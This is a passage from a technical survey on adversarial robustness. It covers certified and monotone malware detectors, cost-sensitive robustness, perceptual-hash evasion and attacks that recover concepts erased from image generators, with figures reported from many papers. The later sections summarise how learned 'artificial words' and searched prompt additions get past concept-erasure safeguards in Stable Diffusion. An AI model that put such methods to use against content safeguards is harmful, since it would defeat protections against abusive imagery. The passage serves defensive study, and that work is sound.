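Each Malimg pixel is one byte of a program, scaled from 0 to 1, so a radius of $r$ covers any change to up to $r$ bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues call this result mainly illustrative. A small edit, such as reordering unrelated instructions, can change a great many bytes without changing what the program does.

### Guarantees that do not depend on distance

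Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, object to malware detectors whose guarantees cover only small changes to the input. A doctored photograph has to look right to a person, but people don't look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can change as much of the program as they like, provided it still works.

Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no sequence of the transformations available to the attacker, however long, can turn a "malicious" verdict into "benign". One way to meet this definition is to use only features that the attacker can increase but not decrease, and a score that never falls when a feature rises, so that a flagged file stays flagged. The definition rules out only this kind of error, and the same transformations might push a harmless file over the threshold. Conversely, they prove that every detector that is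 robust in this sense is equivalent to a score of this kind on suitably processed features.

Features that an attacker cannot reduce are scarce. Their hand-picked set has 40, compared with several thousand in a standard set, and they assume the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applied the same idea to logs of a program's activity and reported some loss of accuracy on complete logs. More recent work still uses distance bounds. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adds random noise to groups of features and certifies predictions against bounded changes, but leaves more complex adversarial malware for future work.

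### The price in false alarms

Every one-sided detector has a setting that makes it look better than it is. In the two-feature example, suppose harmless files are spread evenly over their disc and the defender adds a constant to every score.

| Constant added | Certified Euclidean radius of the malicious file | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 50% |
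| 1 | 1.12 | 100% |
| 100 | 23.3 | 100% |

The boundary already touches the harmless files in the first row, so every increase in the radius raises the false-alarm rate, and the trade-off is poor. In the last row the detector always answers "malware". Like the detector that always answers "not a dog", it is unbeatable but useless. A one-sided radius should therefore be reported with its false-alarm rate, which for a filter in a deployed language model is the overblocking rate.

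Pfrommer and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a surface that depends on both the radius and the threshold. They compare methods only at the threshold where the two accuracies are equal, because computing the full surface is too slow for most rival methods. This makes the comparison fair, but few operators of a malware scanner would choose that threshold, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones.

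Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, cite two earlier attempts to make malware detectors robust by adversarial training. One flagged as many as 85% of harmless files, and the other 67%. Chen and colleagues trained a detector with proofs against limited insertions and deletions in a PDF's internal structure. Across three such properties, they could verify the correct answer for an average of 92.27% of malicious test files, with 0.56% of harmless files flagged. Ordinary PDF detectors flag under 0.1% of harmless files, so the new detector still raised several times as many false alarms.

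### Protecting chosen class changes

With more than two classes, a defender can choose which specific mistakes to guard against. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) record these choices in a cost matrix, where the entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm done if an attacker gets a member of class $j$ labeled as class $k$. Ten classes allow 90 such mislabelings, and an entry of zero means the defender doesn't care about that mislabeling.

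Their training method starts from a proven lower bound $J$ on the gap between the right label's score and a wrong label's score under any permitted attack. If $J$ is positive, the attacker cannot make that change. To the usual training loss they add a penalty for each picture of a protected class,

$$\alpha \, \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k} C_{jk}\, e^{-J_{jk}}\Big),$$

which is close to zero when every change that counts has a large proven gap, and which ignores changes with zero cost. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much robustness matters relative to ordinary accuracy. They compared this with training that penalizes all 90 changes equally. The last two columns show the share of relevant test pictures that each model could *not* certify.

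| Changes that count | Number out of 90 | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 into 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 into any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: even digits into any other digit | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: frog into bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog into any other class | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: animals into vehicles | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% |

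The improvement is generally largest when only a few changes count as errors. Accuracy on untouched digits barely changed, and accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures improved slightly. But the attacker was weak (on CIFAR-10 it could change each pixel by only 2 steps, a quarter of the usual limit), and the proofs were feasible only for small networks.

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to large networks and to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It replaces the runner-up in the smoothing formula with the most common of the wrong labels that matter. Suppose that 60% of the noisy copies of a cat picture are classified as cat, 25% as dog, 10% as deer and 5% as frog. The ordinary radius is $0.46\sigma$. It rises to $0.95\sigma$ if only a change to frog matters, but stays at $0.46\sigma$ if only a change to dog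 matters, because dog was already the runner-up.

They prove that ignoring some errors, unlike merging labels, can never shrink the radius of a given model.

They also trained a model, Margin-CS, that widens the relevant margins. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 cats certified at a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

| Cat errors that count | Ordinary smoothed model | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 22.3% | 54.8% |
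| Bird, deer or dog | 33.6% | 80.4% |
| Dog | 50.4% | 92.4% |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with Margin-CS, at about 67% against 65%, but accuracy on dogs fell. When Xin and colleagues protected cats against every wrong label, the error rate on unaltered cat images fell from 40.1% under MACER, a standard way to train smoothed models, to 11.1%. The share of unaltered dog images labeled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Other mistakes on dogs became rarer, but the total error rate for dogs still rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable in a setting where only errors on cats matter. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used adversarial training to protect chosen classes, had likewise warned that the other classes might lose some accuracy.

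A defender can trade away more accuracy for more robustness. As Xin and colleagues put more weight on robustness in training, the share of cat images certified as robust rose from 22% to 81%, and overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

### Do these gains come from narrowing?

Part of the gain comes from counting fewer kinds of error. In the middle column of the cat table, the certified share more than doubles as the specification narrows, even though the training method stays the same. An attacker can still make the model classify those cats as frogs, but this no longer counts as an error. The model is no harder to attack than before, though the narrower guarantee is still useful if mistaking a cat for a frog is harmless.

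The rest comes from training, and an appendix experiment by Zhang and Evans helps separate the causes. They assigned higher costs to changes that turn a small digit into a much larger one, as a check forger might want. The average certified cost per picture was 85.2 both for an ordinary network and for one trained with the same kind of costs but no robust training, so weighting the errors achieved nothing by itself. Uniform robust training reduced the cost to 1.98, and cost-sensitive robust training reduced it to 0.92. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from robust training, and narrowing the specification roughly halved the remaining cost.

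Even that halving may not be due to narrowing alone. The cost-sensitive model had a separate term for accuracy on untouched pictures and an adjustable weight $\alpha$, while the uniform baseline had neither. None of the binary tasks that Zhang and Evans report includes more than 45 of the 90 changes, so the results don't show what the new training objective would do with all 90. Sparser matrices tend to gain more, which is better evidence that narrowing helps, because the objective is the same throughout.

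Narrowing helps the convex detector differently, by permitting an architecture that could not provide a two-sided guarantee but does provide the speed. The radii were clearly larger only when the budget limited the total change, which suggests that dropping one guarantee does not make inputs safer in general. Pfrommer and colleagues' explanation for that case is that a network depends less on any single pixel as pictures get bigger, so the largest entry of the gradient shrinks. A smoothed classifier with two classes gains nothing from the one-sided requirement unless somebody retrains it or moves its threshold, because there is already only one wrong label.

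The threshold is the hardest cause to rule out in the cat experiment. A model that labels images "cat" more readily will miss fewer cats and mislabel more dogs, and Margin-CS did both. Xin and colleagues' test on photographs of skin lesions is more encouraging. They weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. Margin-CS found 41.3% of the malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% for MACER, and 52% of its "malignant" labels were right, compared with 50%. Moving a threshold to catch more cases usually makes those labels less reliable, so the training probably did improve the model here. It still missed more than half of the malignant lesions on unaltered photographs.

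## Detecting a single malware family

A malware family is a group of malicious programs built from the same code, usually by the same authors or with the same toolkit. Its members differ because the authors keep releasing new versions and disguising old ones. Security companies give families names such as Mokes or DCRat. They also sort malware by what it does, into types such as ransomware and spyware.

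A general malware detector has to flag every malicious program, while a family detector only has to flag members of one family. A signature is usually narrower still. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* that traditional antivirus software computes signatures from a program and its behavior, then looks them up in a database of known malicious signatures. This works well for malware already catalogued but fails on anything new.

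The simplest signature is a fingerprint of a whole file, which stops matching if a single byte changes. Other signatures list several pieces of code or text that must all be present, so they are conjunctions, like the rules that were hard to learn robustly from random examples. Each extra condition narrows the target and reduces false alarms, but it also gives the attacker another way to evade detection, because the signature fails to match if any one condition is not met. A trained family detector can weigh many features together and tolerate the loss of a few.

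Family detectors have a further weakness, because an attacker can evade one by replacing so much code that analysts would call the result a new family. The detector is then correct to let the program through, even though it is still malicious. A general detector does not have this weakness, since its target is any malicious program. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, leaves out family classification partly for a similar reason. Its threat model covers only evasion, and it would need a new definition of robustness to cover programs assigned to the wrong family.

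### The advice to keep the scope narrow

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's influential paper *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examines why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions. It advises defenders to define the target activity as narrowly as possible so that they can tailor the detector to it and make fewer mistakes.

"Outside the Closed World" lists five difficulties in using machine learning to detect network intrusions. Errors do harm, since each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a miss can cause serious damage. Training data are scarce. Normal traffic varies enormously. An operator alerted to something unusual still has to work out what it means. Sound evaluation is hard. The paper also argues that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble its examples than at recognising things unlike any seen before. A detector for a single malware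 family fits this argument well, because it has examples to learn from and its alerts have a clear meaning.

These reasons all concern ordinary error and would apply even if no attacker ever reacted to the detector. Sommer and Paxson discuss evasion separately, as part of their advice to settle on a threat model first. They thought that exploiting a learning system's weaknesses took considerable time and skill, and that most attackers at the time went after whatever victims they could find, so in many settings the other problems deserved attention first. Their paper is therefore good evidence that narrowing reduces mistakes, but weak evidence that it makes a detector harder to attack. Their assumption about time and skill is also much less true today.

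### Changing a program without breaking it

A malware author who alters a program must make sure it still runs and does its damage. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) group the constraints into four kinds: which changes the attacker can make automatically, which behavior must survive them, whether the result looks genuine to an analyst, and whether it withstands automatic clean-up such as the removal of unused code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice researchers run tests.

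A detector usually works on a list of features extracted from the program, and nobody can run that extraction backwards to get a working program from a desired list. Suppose the original program $z$ has features $x$ and the attacker wants to change them by $\delta$. After a series of program edits $T$, the features are

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for side effects, the extra features that changed because the program needed them to keep working. An attack on the feature list is therefore necessary for an attack on the program but doesn't guarantee one.

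Distance between feature lists is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because editing one part of a file can change many features or only a few. In the PDF data that Chen and colleagues used, adding content to one part of a document can change up to 1,195 features, while changing another part affects at most four. Byte counts, which the Malimg certificates relied on, have the same fault.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested a defense that relied on feature distance. DREBIN detects Android malware by adding up weighted features. Sec-SVM, a hardened version, spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. From a collection of about 170,000 apps, the researchers held out 5,952 malicious ones. DREBIN detected 5,330 of these and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The researchers then attacked each detector by adding code to the apps it had detected, and they evaded it with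 every app their tools could process. Adding the code usually took under 100 seconds. Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes, but the altered apps looked about as normal as those that evaded DREBIN. Sec-SVM's detection rate was about 20 percentage points lower than DREBIN's, and its hardening gave almost no protection against this attacker.

Feature distance can also make a detector look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues attacked PDF detectors by editing feature lists without restriction, and the attack succeeded on more than 99% of the lists, averaged over their models. When they turned the lists into actual PDFs, it succeeded on about 6%, because the edits had often broken the document.

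The same attacker can make the same edits to evade a family detector. Narrowing the target could still help if members of the family share some behavior that the attacker can't easily remove. The next defense is built on such features.

### Scores that can only rise

Malware authors can easily add content to a program, but removing something it uses may stop it working. Incer and colleagues exploit this with a monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises, as in the design by Gimenez and colleagues:

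$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

A digital signature from a trusted company shows how they choose the direction of a feature. An attacker can easily strip such a signature from a program but can hardly obtain one for malware, so the feature has the value 1 when the signature is missing. They discarded features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000. Microsoft describes the result simply: a monotone model looks only for malicious features, so an attacker who wants to evade it has to remove some. (A signature that requires several pieces of code to be present is monotone too, which is why padding a file doesn't defeat it.)

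The detector was trained on programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 and tested on scans made just after each training period. It detected 61.9% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector using all the features detected 74.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, so the guarantee lowered the detection rate by about 13 percentage points.

A combined detector recovers most of that loss by flagging a file if either the monotone or the ordinary detector does. In one configuration, it detected 73% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and those files stay flagged whatever the attacker adds. The other 17% were caught only by the ordinary detector and remain open to evasion.

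The guarantee also doesn't help with new malware. Both detectors were trained in March 2013 and did much worse on files from June 2014. The monotone detector detected 44% of the malware and the ordinary one 47%, with false-alarm rates around 4%. The ordinary detector had lost most of its lead by then, but both needed retraining to be of much use.

Choosing monotone features by hand takes expertise, and the choice may be wrong. ERDALT, a framework from Gimenez and colleagues, uses examples of attacks to infer what an attacker can change. This saves labor, but the robustness is then empirical, since an attacker with abilities missing from the examples may evade the detector. *More Is Never Less* (2026) continues work on the approach and covers monotone detectors and attacks that add content.

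### Guarantees for named changes to a PDF

Monotone detectors protect against additions only. Chen and colleagues wanted proofs for deletions as well, and chose PDF malware because a PDF's contents form a tree, with up to 42 main branches in their data. They wrote down properties such as "no insertion within a single branch can make a malicious PDF look harmless". Even this property covers a huge number of changes, since the branch that holds the pages allows $2^{1195}$ combinations of features by itself.

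The training method computed an upper limit on the error over all the changes that a property allows, and adjusted the network to reduce that limit. The table shows the share of malicious test PDFs for which the detector's answer was proven to stay correct under those changes.

| Detector | False alarms | Deletion in one branch | Deletion in two branches | Insertion in one branch | Insertion anywhere |
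|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.15% | 98.51% | 87.47% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Verified for one-branch changes | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Verified for insertion anywhere as well | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

A zero means that there is no proof of protection, not that an attack succeeded. The adversarially trained network has no proven protection against insertions in one branch, yet for 84.6% of the files it withstood the particular attack that Chen and colleagues tried.

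Extending the guarantee to cover insertions anywhere more than tripled the false-alarm rate and reduced the proven protection against deletions in two branches from 85% to 59%.

The detectors did much worse against attackers who ignored the named properties. An automated search that produced working malicious PDFs eventually evaded the detector verified for one-branch changes with every file it started from, though it needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Another attack, which started from harmless documents, succeeded every time against the same detector, 51% of the time against the monotone detector, and 49% of the time against the one also verified for insertion anywhere.

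Chen and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks for the strongest models. The monotone detector failed completely within ten feature changes. The detector with the broadest guarantee still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of attack. That is the best result here against an unrestricted attacker who knew the defense, but the detector has a false alarm rate of nearly 2%.

Chen and colleagues' detectors are still meant to catch every malicious PDF. A named property limits the changes the guarantee covers, which amounts to assuming a weaker attacker. Their results therefore can't show whether a detector with a narrower target is easier to defend, although they show that a guarantee against a few simple changes can also make attacks it doesn't cover harder.

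These proofs also apply only to the files that somebody checks. If malware changes, the share of new files with a proof may fall. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by proving properties for every possible input. Its detector is a collection of if-then rules. A solver searches all inputs for a violation of the property, training removes the violation it finds, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none remain. The method can fail to find an acceptable detector, but it found one in every reported test. The tests covered Twitter spam and websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

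They also used market prices, which measure an attacker's effort better than distance does. On an underground market, Twitter accounts with names of up to four characters cost about $1,598 on average, and those with longer names about $298. They required that the detector never rate an account as less suspicious because its name is longer, so an attacker who wants the benefit of a short name has to pay for it. With five such properties at once, their detector found 81.6% of spam accounts with 2.4% false alarms, while an ordinary detector found 87.0% with 2.3% false alarms.

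### Would a family detector be harder to evade?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a family detector and a general one under the same attacker. Attacks in recent research have mostly targeted general detectors, often with great success. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports evasion rates of 98.35% for malware sorted by family and 92.20% for malware sorted by type. Both rates are for attacks on the general classifier supplied with EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows programs. Only the malware samples differed, so the results don't show how well narrow detectors resist attack.

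*REPLICANT* (2026), which ran 379,680 attack evaluations, reports success rates between 88% and 100% for five attack methods against one common type of detector. Better attacks have also defeated defenses that initially looked strong. In *PAD* (2023), a hardened Android detector called PAD-SMA was still 91% accurate under one adaptive attack and 98% accurate under another. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) evaded PAD-SMA 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten feature changes, and 94.56% of the time with no limit on changes. The certified defense in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* is also for a general detector, and its guarantees are statistical.

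*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) comes closest to testing family detectors, because it evaluates defenses separately on three families. An earlier attack on the general EMBER classifier had produced evasive versions of 98% of DCRat programs, 93% of Mokes programs and 73% of Strab programs. Families evidently differ in how easily they evade the same detector, so a comparison between a family detector and a general one has to test both on the same family. These three families are a biased sample, because they were chosen for the attack's high success rates. The data for each family consist of 250 malicious and 250 clean files. A single false alarm among 250 clean files is a rate of 0.4%, so the measurement is too coarse to show whether a detector would be usable.

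A fair test could follow *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), which sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate and attacks only the malware that all of them detect. Here, the malware would all come from one family, and the attacker would need a new adaptive attack for each detector. The testers would also have to decide whether an attack succeeds if the rewritten program no longer belongs to the family.

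Small training sets could make family detectors easier to poison. Košťál and Jureček found that when mislabeled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. In a training set of 500 files, 0.5% is two or three files. An attacker could plant so few more easily than the same share of a larger set, but whether they would do comparable damage is untested.

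A defender who still needs to catch all malware would need many family detectors, and their false alarms add up. With 1,000 detectors that each flag 0.1% of clean files independently, about 63% of clean files would set off at least one. To keep the total near 0.1%, each detector could flag only about one clean file in a million. Several detectors can help against an attacker who prepares for just one. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that programs altered to evade one detector were generally less effective against others. But they tested programs made for a different detector, and an attacker who knows about the whole set can try to evade every detector in it.

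The most encouraging evidence for narrowing comes from the cryptocurrency-mining sites, a target defined by behavior. Requiring a monotone score reduced detection only from 100% to 99.8%, about one site in the test set, and left false alarms at 0.3%. For malware in general, Incer and colleagues lost 13 percentage points of detection with the same requirement. The loss was probably smaller for mining because mining needs heavy computation, and most of the detector's seven features measure signs of it. Chen, Liao and colleagues considered only one of the seven easy for an attacker to change. Ransomware may offer a similar opportunity, since it has to read and write most of the files on a disk. A family defined by shared ancestry doesn't, unless its members also depend on some behavior that harmless programs lack.

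However, the two experiments differ in much more than the breadth of the target. Incer and colleagues tested on later files and had to throw away half of their features. The mining detector kept all of its features, and its test sites were a random sample from the same collection as its training sites, so it was never tested on a miner built in a new way.

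## Recognising or suppressing a single image concept

A defender who only has to find copies of one known photograph has an unusually narrow and stable target. The photograph stays the same, whereas a malware family changes whenever its developers release a new version.

### Matching one known picture

Online services look for known illegal pictures by comparing fingerprints. Whole-file fingerprints, like the simplest malware signatures, would miss a resized copy, so services use perceptual hashes, which are short codes that change only gradually as a picture changes. One of the simplest, dHash, shrinks the picture to a gray grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records which pixel is brighter in each pair of neighbors in a row. This produces a 64-bit code that is nearly the same for a resized copy.

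The system flags a picture $X$ if its hash is close to that of any picture $X_i$ in a database:

$$d(h(X), h(X_i)) \le T.$$

The distance $d$ is usually the number of bits that differ, and $T$ is a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five hash algorithms at three thresholds each. Apple and some policymakers were then proposing to use hashes to check pictures on users' own devices against a database. The attacker in the paper has a picture from the database and wants to alter it so that it looks the same to a person but no longer matches. The attacker can compute the hash of any picture but doesn't know how the algorithm works. Out of 10,000 attacks on each algorithm, only one failed.

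The altered copies stayed close to the originals. Even at the highest thresholds, an average change of 0.10 per pixel (about 25 steps on the 255-step scale) was enough for 73% of pictures to evade detection by PDQ, Facebook's algorithm, and for at least 83% to evade each of the other four algorithms. This is a larger change than the 8 steps usual in CIFAR-10 experiments, but Jain and colleagues describe changes of this size as imperceptible.

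Raising the threshold makes a system wrongly flag more pictures. The table gives their rough estimates of how many it would wrongly flag each day on WhatsApp, assuming 4.5 billion shared pictures a day and a database of 100,000.

| Algorithm | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
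| pHash without the final rounding to bits | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

An altered copy can still match another picture in the database by accident. At the highest thresholds this happens often, but innocent pictures also often match by accident.

The number of these false alarms depends heavily on the size of the database. At PDQ's lowest threshold, a million false alarms a day is about ten for each picture in the database. At the highest threshold, a single database picture would cause roughly 20,000 a day if matches were independent, or about four for every million pictures shared. A defender with one picture to find can therefore use a much higher threshold, as the calculation for rare target sets suggested. But the attack still succeeded at the highest threshold tested,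 90 bits, and there isn't much room to raise it because unrelated PDQ hashes should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits.

For hashes like pHash, the threshold even comes with a proof. Before rounding, the main step multiplies the shrunken picture by a matrix $A$ whose rows have length 1 and lie at right angles, so a change $\delta$ moves the hash by

$$\lVert A\delta \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

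No change smaller than $T$ can escape detection, and Jain and colleagues show that a change of exactly $T$ can be enough to reach the threshold. Leaving aside the shrinking step, $T$ is an exact certified radius around the known picture. The highest threshold for the unrounded pHash is 1.6 on a 32 × 32 picture, which covers an average change of 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel, or about 13 steps. With 100,000 pictures in the database, this threshold causes false alarms on 15% of innocent pictures. People still recognise a picture after much larger changes, so the certificate covers only a small part of what the defender needs.

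The failure here comes from the enforcement, because distance between hashes is a poor substitute for what people see. People can easily tell whether one picture is a copy of another, and the attacker needed only modest changes. Adding altered copies to the database is unlikely to help, because Jain and colleagues made 50 altered copies of each of 100 pictures and found that the copies' hashes were about as far apart as the threshold. Keeping the algorithm secret may not help much either. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a change that confuses one hash algorithm is likely to confuse many others, and researchers have evaded scanners that run on a company's own servers and accept only limited queries.

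### Birds and bicycles

Unlike a hash, a learned classifier can be trained to recognise what a picture shows, however it was taken. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest to find out whether anyone could build a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, even on the very small task of telling birds from bicycles.

The organisers chose this task for three reasons. People can label the pictures reliably, ordinary networks already reach perfect accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the task is still too hard for a program written by hand. Brown and Olsson (2018) wrote in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that they wanted the contest to be "as easy as possible for the defenders", so they excluded every ambiguous picture, such as a bird riding a bicycle. At least three people had to agree that a picture definitely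 showed one class and definitely not the other. The object also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half of the picture.

The attacker, by contrast, could do almost anything: photograph a new bird, render one in 3D or edit an existing picture, with full access to the defender's code and model. This is a far bigger space than the usual one. Brown and colleagues estimated what share of all possible pictures lies within 16 brightness steps per pixel of some picture in the ImageNet test set. Their formula gives about one in $10^{47,000}$. (The paper prints $10^{4494}$, apparently a slip.)

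A defender's model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To stop models from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The model could abstain on anything an attacker sent, but a single confident mistake on a picture that all the judges agreed on would break the defense. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and successful attackers would get the other half.

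The organizers planned to start the contest only after somebody had beaten a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the picture. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the scores, which count only the 80% of pictures on which each model was most confident. Two undefended networks scored 1.6% and 2.5% under one pixel attack and 4% and 8% under the other. This supports the doubt about Li and colleagues' experiment with digits, because it shows that a strong attacker can fool an undefended network almost completely even when the network has just two very different classes.

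Defended models did far better. An entry from January 2019 scored at least 95% under every attack, and one from December 2019, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, scored 100% under all of them. The repository still describes the organizers as verifying that entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest, and it lists no results from a full contest. It was last changed in September 2020, according to its directory entry on Good First Issue, *unrestricted adversarial examples*.

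The perfect score is weak evidence that a defense would withstand an attacker who can adapt. Brown and colleagues had written a worthless defense that stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the picture and rounding the model's output. The contest defined its target clearly, but without the second phase it did not show whether a defender could enforce such a clear rule against an attacker with nearly unlimited freedom.

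### Erasing one concept from an image generator

The opposite task is to stop an image generator from producing a certain kind of picture. Most research on this, including papers from 2026, uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. The model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's prompt. At each step it predicts the noise in the current picture $x$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture.

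Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen object, style, person or category. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early method, retrains the model to go the opposite way when a prompt names the concept:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x, c) = \epsilon(x) - \eta\,[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x)].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the original model's noise prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength of the push away from the concept. Other methods redirect the concept's name to something harmless, or steer the model away from the concept during image generation.

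Pham, Marshall and colleagues attacked seven such methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). Their attacker has the erased model and some example pictures of the concept, but can't alter the model. The attack uses the examples to learn an artificial word, a list of numbers that takes the place of a real word in the prompt. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over the seven methods.

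| Target | Original model | Erased model | Erased model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single objects | 77.9% | 9.9% | 57.9% |
| Two celebrities | 90.9% | 8.2% | 67.1% |

Nudity was measured by counting exposed body parts across 4,703 pictures. The average count was about 100 for the original model, 26 for the models with nudity erased, and 171 for those same models under attack.

Pham and colleagues suspect that erasure mostly works as a filter on the input, cutting the link between a concept's name and its appearance while leaving the appearance in the model. The artificial words also worked on the original model, and the attack did much worse on concepts that a model had never seen in training. Both results support their explanation. The fault again lies in enforcing the specification. It is clear what a parachute looks like, but the attack on ESD still recovered parachutes in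 94% of pictures.

### Is one object safer than a broad category?

*To Generate or Not?* (2023) tested UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for a short addition to an ordinary prompt. The search took 26 to 39 minutes per prompt on one graphics card. The table shows the attack's success rates against ESD and another early method, Forget-Me-Not.

| Erased concept | ESD | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|
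| Nudity | 76% | 98% |
| Church | 60% | 96% |
| Parachute | 54% | 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | 36% | 100% |
| Van Gogh's style | 32% | 56% |
| Garbage truck | 24% | 98% |

ESD resisted attack better when suppressing any of the individual objects than when suppressing nudity, though its resistance for churches was closer to that for nudity than to that for garbage trucks. With Forget-Me-Not, a narrow target gave protection only if it was a style.

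*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) put nine methods, including its own, PARSE, through both UnlearnDiffAtk and the artificial-word attack.

| Method | Prompt attack: nudity | Prompt attack: garbage truck | Artificial word: nudity | Artificial word: garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| ESD | 44% | 40% | 86% | 94% |
| CA | 27% | 3% | 67% | 93% |
| UCE | 71% | 17% | 71% | 92% |
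| RACE | 32% | 16% | 84% | 93% |
| RECE | 54% | 27% | 47% | 93% |
| AdvUnlearn | 5% | 2% | 68% | 91% |
| AdaVD | 72% | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| STEREO | 5% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| PARSE | 5% | 0% | 3% | 9% |

All nine methods suppressed garbage trucks better than nudity under the prompt attack, but worse under the artificial-word attack. The result reversed partly because the original model draws garbage trucks more reliably than nudity. When the artificial-word results are divided by the original model's rates, ESD, RACE and AdaVD suppress garbage trucks slightly better than nudity, but the other six methods do not.

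A likely explanation is that few ordinary phrases produce images of a garbage truck, while many produce nudity, often without mentioning it. A method that blocks phrases can therefore cover the narrow target more completely. This advantage disappears when the attacker no longer needs real words, so narrowing helped only against the weaker attacker.

The pattern has exceptions even against prompt attacks. *AEGIS* (2026) reports UnlearnDiffAtk results for ten methods on both nudity and churches. Seven resisted attacks better for churches than for nudity, often by a wide margin, but SalUn let through 11% of nudity attacks and 62% of church attacks, and STEREO let through 14% and 28%. The paper's own method, also called AEGIS, had the lowest attack success rates overall, at 8% for nudity and 6% for churches. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version, its rates rose to 27% and 16%.

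Attack success rates can be compared only within a single paper. *AEGIS* reports a 65% success rate against AdvUnlearn on nudity, while *To Erase, or Not to Erase* reports 5% for the same attack. One reason may be that *AEGIS* applied every method to the same part of the generator.

The target's definition matters more here than it did for the hash or the contest, because even a target as narrow as one artist's style has no clear boundary. *To Generate or Not?* counted a picture as a Van Gogh if a style classifier ranked that style first, which gave the 32% for ESD in the table. Counting any picture with Van Gogh among the top three styles raises it to 76%. Nudity is also hard to classify. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, found that NudeNet, the usual detector, often flags censored or harmless pictures, so some attacks reported as successful against nudity erasure may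 have failed.

### Attacks without words

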